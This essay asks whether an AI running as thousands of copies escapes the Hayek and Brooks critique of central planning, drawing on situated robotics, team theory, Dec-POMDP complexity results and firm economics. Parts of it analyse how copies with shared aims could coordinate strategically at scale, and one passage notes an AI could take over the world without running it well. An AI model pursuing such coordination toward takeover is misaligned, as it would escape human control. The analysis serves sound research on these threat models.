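# Many-copy AI as a network of local agents: does it escape the critique of central planning?

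## The critique of central planning and the reply from many copies

In situated robotics, a robot acts on what its sensors register at the moment and keeps little or no stored model of its surroundings. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, and a few others developed the approach in the mid-1980s. They were reacting against robots that mapped a room in detail, made a plan from the map and then carried it out. Those robots were slow and coped badly when the room changed. Economists have an older, similar argument against centrally planned economies. Some people combine the two arguments and conclude that an AI could not act strategically at the scale of a society, because it would also be a central planner.

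One reply to the critique is that a company can run thousands of copies of a trained AI model at once, each working on its own task with its own information. Copies that each react to their own situation don't look much like a central planner, so the critique may not apply to them. Judging this reply requires knowing what went wrong with the early robots, what exactly the critique claims, and what a "copy" of an AI is.

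### Robots that planned first

Shakey, which the Californian research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, is the best known of the early mobile robots. Others included Stanford's Cart and Hilare, which belonged to a group in Toulouse. Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), called their common design sense-model-plan-act. The robot took readings of the room, and a program turned them into a two- or three-dimensional model. A planner then worked entirely inside the model to find a series of actions that would reach the goal, including a path for the robot to follow. The robot moved only after the planner had finished.

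All three robots used large external computers and worked in places that their builders had simplified for them. Shakey's room held big blocks and wedges with a different matte colour on each side, under controlled lighting. The robots were still very slow. Brooks recalls in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018) that the Cart took about 15 minutes to move one metre. Perception and model-building took most of the computing time, while planning and acting took little.

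The slowness made the robots brittle. While the Cart computed, the sun moved, and the moving shadows confused the program that estimated the Cart's position. In some of Shakey's runs, an experimenter called the "gremlin" secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not detect the move as it happened, but it might detect the change later if it affected the current subtask. The researchers had assumed, at least implicitly, that they would solve the static case and then extend the solution to a changing world. According to Brooks, nobody ever extended any of these systems that way.

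Brooks (1987), in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do*, also argued that planning has a problem faster computers would not solve. A plan has to stop at some level of detail, and any level is arbitrary. One planner issues the step "move from A to B", another turns that into a path, and another may work out how to accelerate the motors. At the bottom there is always a program that simply does the right thing in a tight feedback loop with the world. His example is a robot arm that fits a peg into a hole. An arm that follows exact positions needs an extremely precise model of the hole, but an arm that holds the peg at a tilt and pushes with a suitable force can slide it along the surface until a corner drops in, without the program ever tracking the arm's precise position. If a feedback loop can replace the lowest planner, Brooks saw no reason why other loops should not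 replace the planners above it.

### Layers without a centre

He based the subsumption architecture on this idea. Its control program is a stack of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors by itself. Engineers get the lowest layer working on a real robot, then add another without changing the first. A higher layer can override a lower one by blocking its output or replacing its input, but the lower layer resumes when the higher one stops sending signals.

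*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a family of such robots. The lowest layer of one of them, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away from the obstacle, so it sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then quickly moved away. A second layer gave it a new random heading about every ten seconds. A third picked out distant places and steered towards them while the avoidance layer kept working.

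The robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The modules that generated its behaviour sent one another no messages. One module found a can with a laser and turned the robot until its arm lined up with the can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would retract as if it had found the can itself. Each module responded to a change that another module (or a person) had made in the physical world. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out, provided the robot senses it well enough and often enough.

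A robot called Toto had a map but no central model. Each new landmark activated a small module to represent it, and modules for neighbouring landmarks linked up. When someone pressed a button for a destination, activation spread outwards from the destination's module along the links, and the robot followed it. No part of Toto held the whole route. Brooks took this as a sign that the techniques should scale well, though in the same paper he listed getting many modules, "more than a dozen", to work together productively as an unsolved problem. In 2018 he could point to more than 20 million household robots descended from the approach, but he conceded that such systems still could not re-plan wholesale as symbolic planners can.

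### The critique in premises

Without the robots, the situated critique comes to this:

1. The facts that decide whether an action succeeds are mostly local. They are available where the action happens and hard to send elsewhere in full.
2. These facts change faster than a central decision-maker can collect them and refresh its model.
3. A long plan has many steps, and errors in the model and in the steps compound.
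4. Therefore a central planner that works from an internal model will fail in a large, changing world, and will fail worse as the world grows and the plan lengthens.

To illustrate premise 3 with numbers, if each step of a plan succeeds 99 times in 100, independently, and nothing corrects a failure, a plan of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. The early robots had a similar problem. They could not measure exactly how far they had moved or, worse, how far they had turned, so the error in their maps grew with every metre from the start.

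The same history also shows the limits of the premise. In 1985 Brooks and Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Toulouse, independently published a way to correct a robot's map. When the robot recognises a landmark it has seen before, it can work back through the observations in between and make all of them more accurate. Other researchers turned this into a statistical method, simultaneous localisation and mapping, which is now part of the basis for self-driving cars. Robots with explicit maps eventually worked in the changing world outdoors, once their programs checked the map against the world often enough. So premise 3 holds for plans that run without correction, and premise 2 depends on how fast the centre can refresh its model, which is no longer limited to the Cart's 1979 pace of 15 minutes per metre.

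### From robots to society

Premise 1 comes more from economics than from robotics. As Acemoglu (2023) summarizes it, Friedrich Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" argues that no central authority can adequately collect and process the scattered, incomplete information on which an economy runs. In a passage reproduced by the economics site Econlib (2010), Hayek adds that statistics cannot capture the circumstances of a particular time and place, so a planner would have to find some way to leave decisions that depend on those circumstances to the "man on the spot".

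Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the critique of central planning to AI most directly in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025). They argue that a "singleton", a single superintelligent system or steering committee with total control over the world, would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person", and perhaps a probe in every brain to allocate everything well. Thinking Machines, an AI company, makes a similar argument in a Wall Street Journal passage relayed by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2026). It describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting", and concludes that gathering it for a centralised intelligence meets the same obstacle that central planning met. Both arguments start from Hayek, while the version in premises above combines his argument with Brooks's.

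François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, wrote an essay against the idea of runaway self-improvement in AI. He argued that intelligence is always part of a broader system, and that nobody can make a "brain in jar" arbitrarily intelligent independently of its situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such a runaway is possible, answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky was not aware of any major technical voice in the field who had claimed that intelligence could be independent of its situation. He thought the important question was how wide a range of situations a mind can handle, and the human range is wide enough to include the Moon. That is a fair answer to Chollet, but it does not refute the three premises, since a mind that can handle any situation may still be unable to keep track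 of all of them at once.

The step from robots and economies to an AI's strategy is weaker than it first looks. Drago and Laine note in a footnote that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well, just as governments can hold a territory while badly mismanaging it. Hayek's planner has to serve ends that only millions of separate people know, whereas an AI with its own aim needs only enough local knowledge to achieve it. The critique is therefore strongest against an AI that tries to manage a whole economy, and it weakens as the aim gets narrower. Brooks does not rely on it in the 2018 essay, where he is sceptical about superintelligence because of how long he expects the research to take.

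### The reply in premises

One way to resist the critique is to deny its premises. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, models AI as a technology that writes down previously tacit knowledge and greatly expands the capacity to process it. Both effects erode the advantage of the person on the spot and favour central control. The reply from many copies is instead that the AI in question is not a central planner, which can be true even if every premise holds.

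The reply depends on the fact that one trained AI model can run as many copies. A neural network is defined by its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts to improve the network's outputs. After training, an operator can load the same weights on as many machines as the budget allows, and each running process is a copy, or instance. Copies differ in their context, which is the text and data each one is working from, such as its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of its actions so far. Copies with the same context behave alike, apart from any randomness in how they generate output, but they may behave quite differently when their contexts differ. One copy has no access to what another has read unless something passes it on.

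Dwarkesh Patel has come nearest to stating the reply, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google with a million AI engineers, copied from the best ones with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact, and with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing its 30,000 middle managers. He gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Patel is explaining why such a firm would grow quickly, not answering Hayek or Brooks. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* attributes the same idea to its opponents, that AI could "simply replace the human participants" in the market. The full argument below is a reconstruction from pieces like these.

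1. The critique applies to a system in which one decision-maker gathers the information, holds the model and issues the plan.
2. An AI can run as thousands of copies, and each copy's context can fill with information from that copy's own surroundings.
3. Each copy can act on that information at once, without waiting for a centre. It is the man on the spot.
4. Because the copies share weights, they share skills and, roughly, aims, so their separate actions can add up to a common strategy that nobody has issued as a plan.
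5. Therefore an AI that runs this way is not a central planner, and the critique gives no reason to think it cannot act strategically at scale.

The conclusion removes an objection but leaves open whether such a system would in fact act strategically. Premise 4 needs the most scrutiny, because the first three would be just as true of a crowd of strangers. Yudkowsky offered some support for treating the copies as one actor when he wrote that it matters little whether we imagine a system as "a hundred agents or a single agency", so long as it behaves coherently from outside. Premise 4 asserts that this condition is met.

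### Three things "many copies" can mean

The reply changes a good deal depending on how the copies relate to one another, and people who make it seldom say which arrangement they mean.

If the copies never communicate, the only central element is their weights, which fixed their dispositions before any of them started. This arrangement escapes the critique completely but isolates the copies. If one copy in a thousand finds that a bridge is closed, each of the others has to go there to find out. Isolation hardly matters when one success is enough, because an operator can run N copies independently and keep whichever succeeds (best-of-N). Silent copies can also influence one another by changing a shared environment, as Herbert's modules did, a process biologists call stigmergy. But Herbert's modules shared a single body, and Brooks credits the physical demands on that body with settling conflicts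 between behaviours. Copies scattered across the internet would lack that way of settling conflicts.

Copies can also exchange messages as peers. A copy that finds the bridge closed can send one message to each copy that needs to know, and the copies can divide up work or argue about what to do next. No copy needs all the information. But they have to reach agreement somehow, and each message uses some of the receiving copy's context and time, leaving less of both for its own surroundings. Patel expects this overhead to nearly vanish in future systems, because models would share their internal representations directly instead of writing to each other, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

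The copies may instead work under an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, hands out the parts and merges the results. Patel's automated firm has a "mega-Sundar" at its centre that constantly sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they have learned, so that everything flows "from a single coherent vision". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) raises the question of who rules the country. In a system with an orchestrator, the orchestrator does, and its role is much like a central planner's.

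Hayek's remark about the man on the spot applies especially to this last arrangement, because he argued that a centre would have to delegate. An orchestrator with a thousand copies under it can do so unusually easily. If it hands out goals and leaves the means to the copies, it can get by with a rough model of the world. If it dictates each step, it needs a model as full and current as the one Shakey's planner needed, and it has to build that model from the copies' reports.

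## What the reply proves and what it leaves open

The many-copies reply is right that an agent working where the facts are doesn't need anyone else to hold a model of those facts. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies, each maintaining a piece of software for one customer. Each copy reads its customer's files, runs the tests and sees the error messages. If a customer changes a password, only that customer's copy has to notice. No machine holds a picture of all thousand customers, and such a picture would be out of date before anyone finished it. The situated critique is right that the facts are local and change quickly, but this does no harm here because each copy needs only its own customer's facts.

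Hayek's 1945 essay defending the man on the spot distinguishes general knowledge, such as scientific rules, from knowledge of particular facts, such as which carriers are travelling half empty this week or who has surplus stock to cover a shortage. Experts can in principle gather the general kind in one place. A copy of the AI has a good deal of both, with general knowledge in its weights and particular facts in its context.

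Cosmos Institute would dispute that a copy has the second kind. Its example is a bank manager who meets a borrower and senses that something is wrong. She takes in his posture, the rhythm of his speech and the difference from their last meeting as one impression, whereas a machine gets only what somebody chose to record. This objection is serious for loan meetings but much weaker for software, where the files and error messages are themselves the circumstances. The claim that a copy is the man on the spot is therefore safest in software. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, made the related argument that operating systems and databases are real environments in which to study agents.

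But the thousand maintenance copies have no strategy, because they do unrelated jobs. In a strategy, what one agent should do depends on what the others are doing or have found out. The example works only because the copies' jobs don't depend on each other in this way.

### The dilemma

Suppose first that the copies never communicate. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991), a cognitive scientist's response to Brooks, describes a task they could still complete. In a jigsaw puzzle, whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap in front of the player. A correct placement never spoils another, so the player has no reason to look ahead. A thousand silent copies could complete one enormous jigsaw correctly, although some would waste time reaching for the same piece.

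Kirsh's contrasting case is making tea for guests. The number of guests determines how much water and how many cups and biscuits are needed, and whoever loads the tray has to remember what is still missing. Sensing only what happens at the teapot's spout doesn't provide this information. Once someone has decided the quantities, simple local control can handle the pouring and stirring.

Most of what people would call strategy is more like the tea example than the jigsaw example. Suppose the thousand copies are buying parts for one large project and a component runs short. Each copy notices the shortage and orders a small reserve. Together, these orders empty the market and raise the price for the whole project. No copy made a mistake, given what it could see. To avoid emptying the market, at least some copies would have had to know what the others were ordering.

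If the copies communicate, local knowledge has to travel, either in full or as a summary. If every copy sends full reports to every other, each has to read 999 reports, which repeats the central planner's job a thousand times. Summaries take much less work to read, but somebody has to decide what goes into them, and they leave out the odd particulars that Hayek cared about. In either case, the facts may change while the reports are on their way. The central planner faced the same problems, and they return in proportion to how much the copies need to know about one another. We can't tell how large they are by reasoning alone, but the formal results on communication address that question.

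### Shared aims, conventions and local plans

The copies share weights and therefore, roughly, aims. This would remove disagreements about ends but not the problem in the example, where the buyers all wanted the project to succeed and lacked information about each other.

Having the same dispositions can even make coordination worse. Suppose a thousand copies that don't communicate face a thousand equally urgent tasks. If each copy picks a task at random, any given task is left undone with probability (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If instead all the copies reason their way to the same "most sensible" task, they do that task a thousand times and leave the other 999 undone.

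A convention solves this. The operator gives every copy a number, and each copy takes the task with its own number. The copies cover all the tasks without messaging each other, much as drivers avoid collisions by keeping to one side of the road. But somebody had to choose the rule and hand out the numbers beforehand. If fifty copies crash, their fifty tasks go undone, because the copies that could take them over don't know about the crashes.

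Brooks's robots depended on the same kind of advance work. Kirsh notes that they needed no arbitrator at run time because the designer had wired in which behaviours take precedence. To respond well to every kind of failure, a reactive system would need an enormous range of prepared responses, which only a designer who had thought the cases through could supply. In Kirsh's phrase, such a designer has "compiled his answer". Training and conventions do this for copies, so part of the central planning still happens, but earlier. This saves work because an operator does it only once, but like any plan made in advance, it can't take later events into account.

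Because the copies share weights, one copy can predict another by asking what it would do itself, an advantage that a crowd of strangers lacks. Two copies that lose their connection halfway through a job might both think of leaving a note in the same folder, because it seems the natural place to both. This works as long as the other copy's context is similar enough, or easy enough to guess. It fails when the other copy has just learned something surprising, which is when coordination matters most.

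The copies can also plan locally. In the tea example, a host can tell each helper "twelve guests at four o'clock", and each helper works out a plan around that fact. This seems to me the most promising arrangement, because the helpers' plans fit together without anyone needing the whole picture.

One-line summaries stop being enough when the parts of a task depend on each other at many points. If two copies rewrite two halves of a program that constantly call each other, almost any change in one half can break the other. Copies can send fewer messages by leaving traces in a shared workspace, as social insects do, but other copies still have to find and read those traces.

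The dilemma is therefore a matter of degree. When a few numbers are enough to make separate plans fit together, the copies get most of the benefit of local knowledge with few of the drawbacks of a centre. Those drawbacks grow as more details of one copy's work affect another's, and when every detail does, they are nearly as great as they would be with a centre.

### Whether a copy is reactive at all

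The reply draws some of its appeal from Brooks's robots, which did well without a central model, but the comparison is doubtful. The can-collecting robot Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds. A copy of a language model, by contrast, reads instructions, writes out a plan, keeps the plan in its context and compares options in words. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* puts the amount that the models of 2025 could take in at once at roughly 200,000 to a million tokens (word fragments), which is hundreds of pages to a couple of thousand.

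Such a copy also seems to have concepts in Kirsh's sense. For him, an agent with the concept "red" can apply it to apples and to paint, combine it with other concepts, and consider hypothetical cases. He allowed that a system might do all this without storing anything that looks like a symbol, so it doesn't matter much that a neural network contains only numbers.

This protects the reply from an otherwise very damaging objection. Kirsh lists activities that cues in the immediate surroundings cannot settle. He puts those involving other agents first, because they often require predicting what the others will do. The list also includes taking precautions against distant events, following advice, and solving problems such as how much paper a parcel needs. Strategic settings demand even more, because the effect of an action depends on how colleagues and opponents interpret it. An agent therefore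 has to see them as agents in a common world and consider how they would interpret different moves. Purely reactive copies could hardly begin to do this. Copies of a language model can at least try. Because they share a language, they can also understand one another's reports, whereas Kirsh thought advice would be useless to a creature that knows the world only from its own position.

A defender of Brooks can answer Kirsh without relying on language models. Brooks maintains in *New Approaches to Robotics* that his approach had already demonstrated representations, expectations, plans and goals, without their traditional central role. Toto is a fair example, since its map was spread over many small modules and it even predicted which landmark it would meet next. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, also finds this kind of non-centralised cognition promising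 for "full-blown intelligent agents", though not for conscious ones. Kirsh conceded that nobody could know how far the world can direct behaviour until somebody had built creatures with hundreds of procedures waiting to be triggered. The answer is weakest where several agents interact, which is the point that matters here. Toto had no colleagues or opponents to predict, and predicting what a group of robots would do from the rules given to each was still an open problem for Brooks in 1991.

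The gain has a drawback. A copy that represents and plans is a small sense-model-plan-act system whose internal model is its context. If it relies on a file it read an hour ago and the file has since changed, its model is wrong, as Shakey's was after the gremlin moved the block. When many copies edit the same files, they can cause this problem for each other.

The remedy is to look again often, which planning allows. *Intelligence without Robots* describes a "softbot", a software agent for UNIX under development at the University of Washington. Work on it led the researchers there to study planning with incomplete information and ways of interleaving planning with execution. An agent can be situated without being reactive. So the better version of the reply is that copies are local planners, each with a model small enough to keep up to date. This version is easier to believe, but the success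 of robots that worked without such models is no longer much evidence for it.

### "Decentralised" is not yet a design

Local planners still need a way to fit their plans together, and the word "decentralised" doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Selling Nonapples*, tells of a workman whose wooden wagon keeps catching fire and who proposes to build the next one from "nonwood". That covers every material except wood, so the workman still has to choose one. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about the subsumption architecture, which he describes as not synchronous, not serial, not centralised and not planning. Synchrony stops processes from interfering with each other by keeping them to a common clock, and an engineer who gives it up has to find another way to do this. In Brooks's robots, the programmer decided to add a module that lifts a blocked leg higher, and had to make sure that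 it worked with all the other modules.

His contrasting example is Sebastian Thrun, whose team built Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge. The race covered 212 kilometres of desert, and teams learned the course only two hours before the start. Yudkowsky recalls Thrun crediting the win to a shared way of representing uncertainty, which let the car combine readings from many sensors. Thrun had earlier written a programming language with built-in probability distributions and used it to program a robot that delivered mail along corridors. The robot needed 137 lines of code and less than two hours of training. Thrun estimated that comparable systems usually needed at least a hundred times as much code.

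One of Thrun's criticisms, which Yudkowsky paraphrases, applies directly to copies. A robot in a hallway can end up in either of two places that look alike, and only the history of its route distinguishes them. Two copies may likewise face identical error messages with different causes, while the history that distinguishes them is in a third copy's context. Accurate local observation is then not enough for either copy to act on.

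Readers defended Brooks in the comments under the post. One had asked a roboticist whose German team had won the robot-soccer world cup. The roboticist said people liked subsumption because it worked really well and was the simplest way to program many things, and that as far as he knew, all the top teams of the time used it. Yudkowsky, who had written that it was "nearly impossible to program", now treated his information as unsettled until he saw more evidence. Another reader pointed out that asynchronous communication is quite specific, since a process checks for messages when convenient, as people check their mailboxes, and argued that working robots prove there is a real architecture. Yudkowsky answered that almost any idea in AI can be made to work on a few examples, and that the trouble starts when people scale it up.

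A third reader asked about markets, which work without a central processor. Yudkowsky agreed that the huge space of asynchronous designs must contain some good ones, for anybody who can find them. The market example helps his case, because markets depend on mechanisms that the phrase "no centre" doesn't describe. Prices condense scarcity in many places into a number that a buyer can act on without knowing the reasons for it, and courts enforce contracts.

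His objection doesn't refute the reply, then, but it shows a gap in the fourth premise, that the actions of copies with the same weights "can add up to a common strategy". The premise is incomplete without a mechanism that makes them add up. This could be a convention, a price, a vote or a shared list of tasks, each with its own drawbacks and ways of failing. It could also be an orchestrator, but that would bring back much of the central planner.

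Training could supply some of the machinery. One commenter observed that people see ants following simple rules and expect to write some of their own, but the ants have a very complicated set of simple rules that evolution took millions of years to find. Brooks's programmers had to find theirs by hand. A language model learns from a great deal of text in which people make arrangements with one another, and engineers can train it further on group tasks. But rewarding one copy for doing its own job well doesn't guarantee that a thousand copies will work well together.

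### If local knowledge can travel

All of this assumes that local knowledge is hard to move. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig expect AI to make it easy, and in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* they model what would follow. In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each party decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. They then split the proceeds by Shapley value, which is what each party adds, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined. Owning the café improves a manager's bargaining position, so ownership affects how hard the manager tries.

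Two numbers decide who should own the cafés. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of that productivity which the manager could get alone, compared with working alongside headquarters. The part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Headquarters' own incentive is never weaker under central ownership. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better when

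λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could achieve a fifth as much alone (α = 0.2), coordination has to make effort at least 1.6 times as productive.

Hayek's argument limits what can be transferred. Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, and the manager cannot pass that knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the café, and its ownership gives the manager less reason to learn. Local ownership is therefore better, however large λ is. If AI turns the manager's knowledge into records that headquarters can use, this limit no longer holds and the inequality applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, whose central analysts can now learn from sales data what only the shopkeeper once knew.

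Headquarters also has limited attention. If it can process only K of N local units, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a thousand units and α = 0.2, λ must be above about 12 for a headquarters that can handle a hundred of them, but only above about 1.2 for one that can handle all thousand. The two economists expect AI to raise K a great deal, so they predict larger firms and less local autonomy. An early case is the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, whose central computer system in the 1980s set each shop's mixing and baking times using live forecasts of customer traffic. This central planning worked because the aim was narrow and the information was fresh.

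The model fits copies imperfectly. Its case for local control depends on managers who need a personal reason to make an effort, whereas copies with a common aim don't demand a share in return. Without that incentive problem, only physical and practical reasons for local control remain, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several. A trading program beside the exchange reacts sooner than one far away, a drone may have milliseconds to respond, and a lander on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Machines that react to one another also create new contingencies faster than anyone can write rules for them.

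Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention that the same logic can favour local decision-making. If headquarters' own knowledge becomes easy to send out, local units can handle decisions that they couldn't handle before. Copying a model's weights onto a thousand machines transfers knowledge in this way, and very completely. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still think that the centre keeps its advantage where local decisions strongly affect one another.

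The prospect of local knowledge becoming easy to move and the reply from many copies both count against the claim that AI can't act strategically at scale. If local knowledge becomes easy to move, a well-informed orchestrator may be enough, and the sceptic's objection to central planning is much weaker. If it stays hard to move but the copies' tasks hardly affect one another, copies that don't communicate are enough. The sceptic's case therefore depends on tasks in which knowledge is hard to move and actions are tightly linked.

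Cosmos Institute gives a reason to think such tasks are common, at least in business. Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. No central database could have held the result in advance. A copy on the spot could run an experiment like that, and for a while it would be the only copy that knew the result.

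## What theory says coordination costs

In economics, copies that want the same outcome but see different things form a team. Radner (2018), in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, describes a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. Jacob Marschak began the theory in the 1950s and developed it with Roy Radner, in drafts such as Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). The theory assumes shared aims, which the many-copies reply also needs, so any remaining costs come from information alone.

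In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) describes a team whose members know how likely each state of the world is but not which one will occur. Each member observes part of the state and then makes a decision. An organiser chooses every member's decision rule in advance to give the best expected result for the team, and each rule may use only what that member knows. To value extra messages, the organiser works out the best rules again with those messages allowed. The improvement in the expected result is the most the messages are worth.

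As with conventions, part of the central planning happens in advance. *Incentives in Teams* describes the model as particularly appropriate for large organisations, including centrally planned economies.

### A shared stock

Suppose 1,000 copies share a stock of 640 units a day, perhaps hours on laboratory machines. Each day, each copy needs one unit with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and sees only its own need. The total need averages 600, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15. The copies can therefore follow the rule "take a unit if you need one" without exchanging messages, and they will overdraw the stock on only about one day in 200, usually by a few units.

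The standard deviation falls from about a quarter of the average need with ten copies to under 3% with a thousand. Arrow and Radner (1979) proved a related result in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* for a team with one fully informed resource manager and many process managers who each know only their own conditions. If those conditions are independent and identically distributed, telling every process manager about all the others' conditions adds approximately nothing per process once the team is large.

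Suppose a faulty software update raises every copy's chance of needing a unit from 0.6 to 0.8. The group needs about 800 units and falls about 160 short. The shortfall grows in proportion to the group, so it doesn't average out. No copy can detect it from its own site, because copies need a unit on most ordinary days too. If such shocks come one day in 20, a copy that needs a unit should raise its estimate that today is a shock day only from 5% to 6.6%.

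The remedy takes little communication. One agent asks 100 copies whether they need a unit. About 60 say yes on an ordinary day and about 80 on a bad one, so a cut-off at 70 tells the two apart about 98 times in 100. On a bad day the agent sends everyone a single warning, and each copy in need then takes a unit with probability three quarters, which brings the total taken back to about 600. Around 200 copies in need go without, but the stock lasts. The agent that counts the replies is a kind of centre, but its only information about the other copies' sites is the number that said yes.

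Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied how far such small messages can go. They picture an engineer who programs computers to run an automated production system over channels of limited capacity, which is close to the position of somebody deploying copies. A resource manager divides a scarce input among n enterprises, and each enterprise also makes a local decision of its own. Groves and Radner compared four arrangements:

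- nobody communicates;
- the manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the quantity it demands;
- each enterprise sends the manager everything it knows about its own production, and the manager tells the enterprises the total supply;
- everybody knows everything.

Sending the manager only demands was worth exactly as much as sending full reports. Complete communication was better, but its advantage stayed below a fixed amount however many enterprises there were, while the value of communicating grew at least in proportion to their number. The percentage loss from using only prices and demands therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of enterprises grows. This supports the many-copies reply, since one number per copy can be nearly enough. But the result depends on output having a particular quadratic form and on local conditions being independent, and the software update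 breaks the independence assumption.

Averaging also fails when a result depends on the scarcest part. In Arrow's example, each manager holds a supply of a different resource, and one unit of a joint product takes one unit of each. The resources also have less valuable uses elsewhere. With full information, every manager would commit an amount equal to the smallest supply. Arrow shows that without it, the best rule is for each manager to commit whatever is available, up to the same fixed amount.

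Suppose each supply is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and one unit of every resource together is worth half as much elsewhere as in the joint product. With two managers, the ceiling rule captures 62.5% of the gain from joint production that full information would allow. With ten managers it captures 36%, and with a hundred, 31%. A large software release that has to wait for its slowest module has much the same structure, and there a team whose members don't communicate does worse as it grows.

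### How hard the best rules are to find

The best rules for the shared stock are easy to guess. For the general case, computer scientists use a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of states S that the world can be in;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Ωᵢ;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ) of moving from state s to s′, which depends on what all m agents do;
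- the probability O(o₁, …, oₘ | a₁, …, aₘ, s′) that the agents observe o₁ to oₘ;
- one reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ), which the whole team shares;
- a number of steps T.

An agent's local policy gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have had so far, and a joint policy is one local policy per agent. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that, for two or more agents, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward is NEXP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in exponential time. No method can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

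A single agent with the same partial view of the world has an easier problem, which is PSPACE-complete. It can summarize everything it has seen as a probability for each state and use those probabilities to choose its next action. These probabilities aren't enough for a team member, because its best action also depends on what the others will do, which in turn depends on what they have seen.

The proof uses a tiling problem to show the difficulty. A huge board must be covered with tiles, under rules about which tiles may lie side by side. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must follow the rules. Because the agents can't communicate, they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both have memorised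 the same correct tiling of the entire board.

This result counts against the idea that training could supply perfect conventions for every situation. But it concerns only the best possible policy in the worst case, so a group of copies could still do well on the problems it actually meets. The difficulty is also in computing the policies beforehand, since an agent that already has its policy only has to look up the next action.

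Structure can make the problem far easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. In the easiest case, each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world and the rewards add up, so the team's problem splits into separate problems for single agents. The thousand maintenance copies with one customer each fit this case. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help, though. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best solution stays in NEXP. They also found that letting agents exchange messages didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class they studied.

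Those messages could carry a cost. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that if messages are free, instant and error-free, no way of using them does better than having every agent report every observation. All the agents then have the same complete history, so the team is equivalent to one merged agent with everybody's observations and actions. Finding its best plan is PSPACE-complete, as it is for any single agent with a partial view. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) builds on this by using plans made for the merged agent instead of solving the decentralised problem directly.

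The merged agent is in effect a central planner with a perfect and immediate view of everything its members see, so the situated critique has little force against it. Patel expects future copies to come close to this condition by sharing their internal representations. Even then, if 1,000 copies have two options each, the merged agent has to choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations at every step.

### Pooling facts and searching for them

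Real messages sometimes go missing, or the recipient misreads them. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to message one another and treats the team as a Dec-POMDP. It gives two simple formulas for what happens as a team grows.

In the first case, each of N agents holds one fact, and the task requires somebody to have all of them. Let q be the probability that a single transfer succeeds, meaning that one agent sends its fact and the recipient reads it and records it correctly. If transfers are independent, a given recipient ends up with everything with probability

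q^(N−1).

In the second case, any one agent can solve the task alone, with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is best-of-N, and it rises with every agent added. The table uses q = 0.99 and p = 0.01, and also gives the number of deliveries if every agent sends its fact to every other agent.

| Agents | One recipient has every fact | At least one search succeeds | Deliveries, all to all |
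|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86% | 15% | 240 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | about 0.004% | 99.996% | 999,000 |

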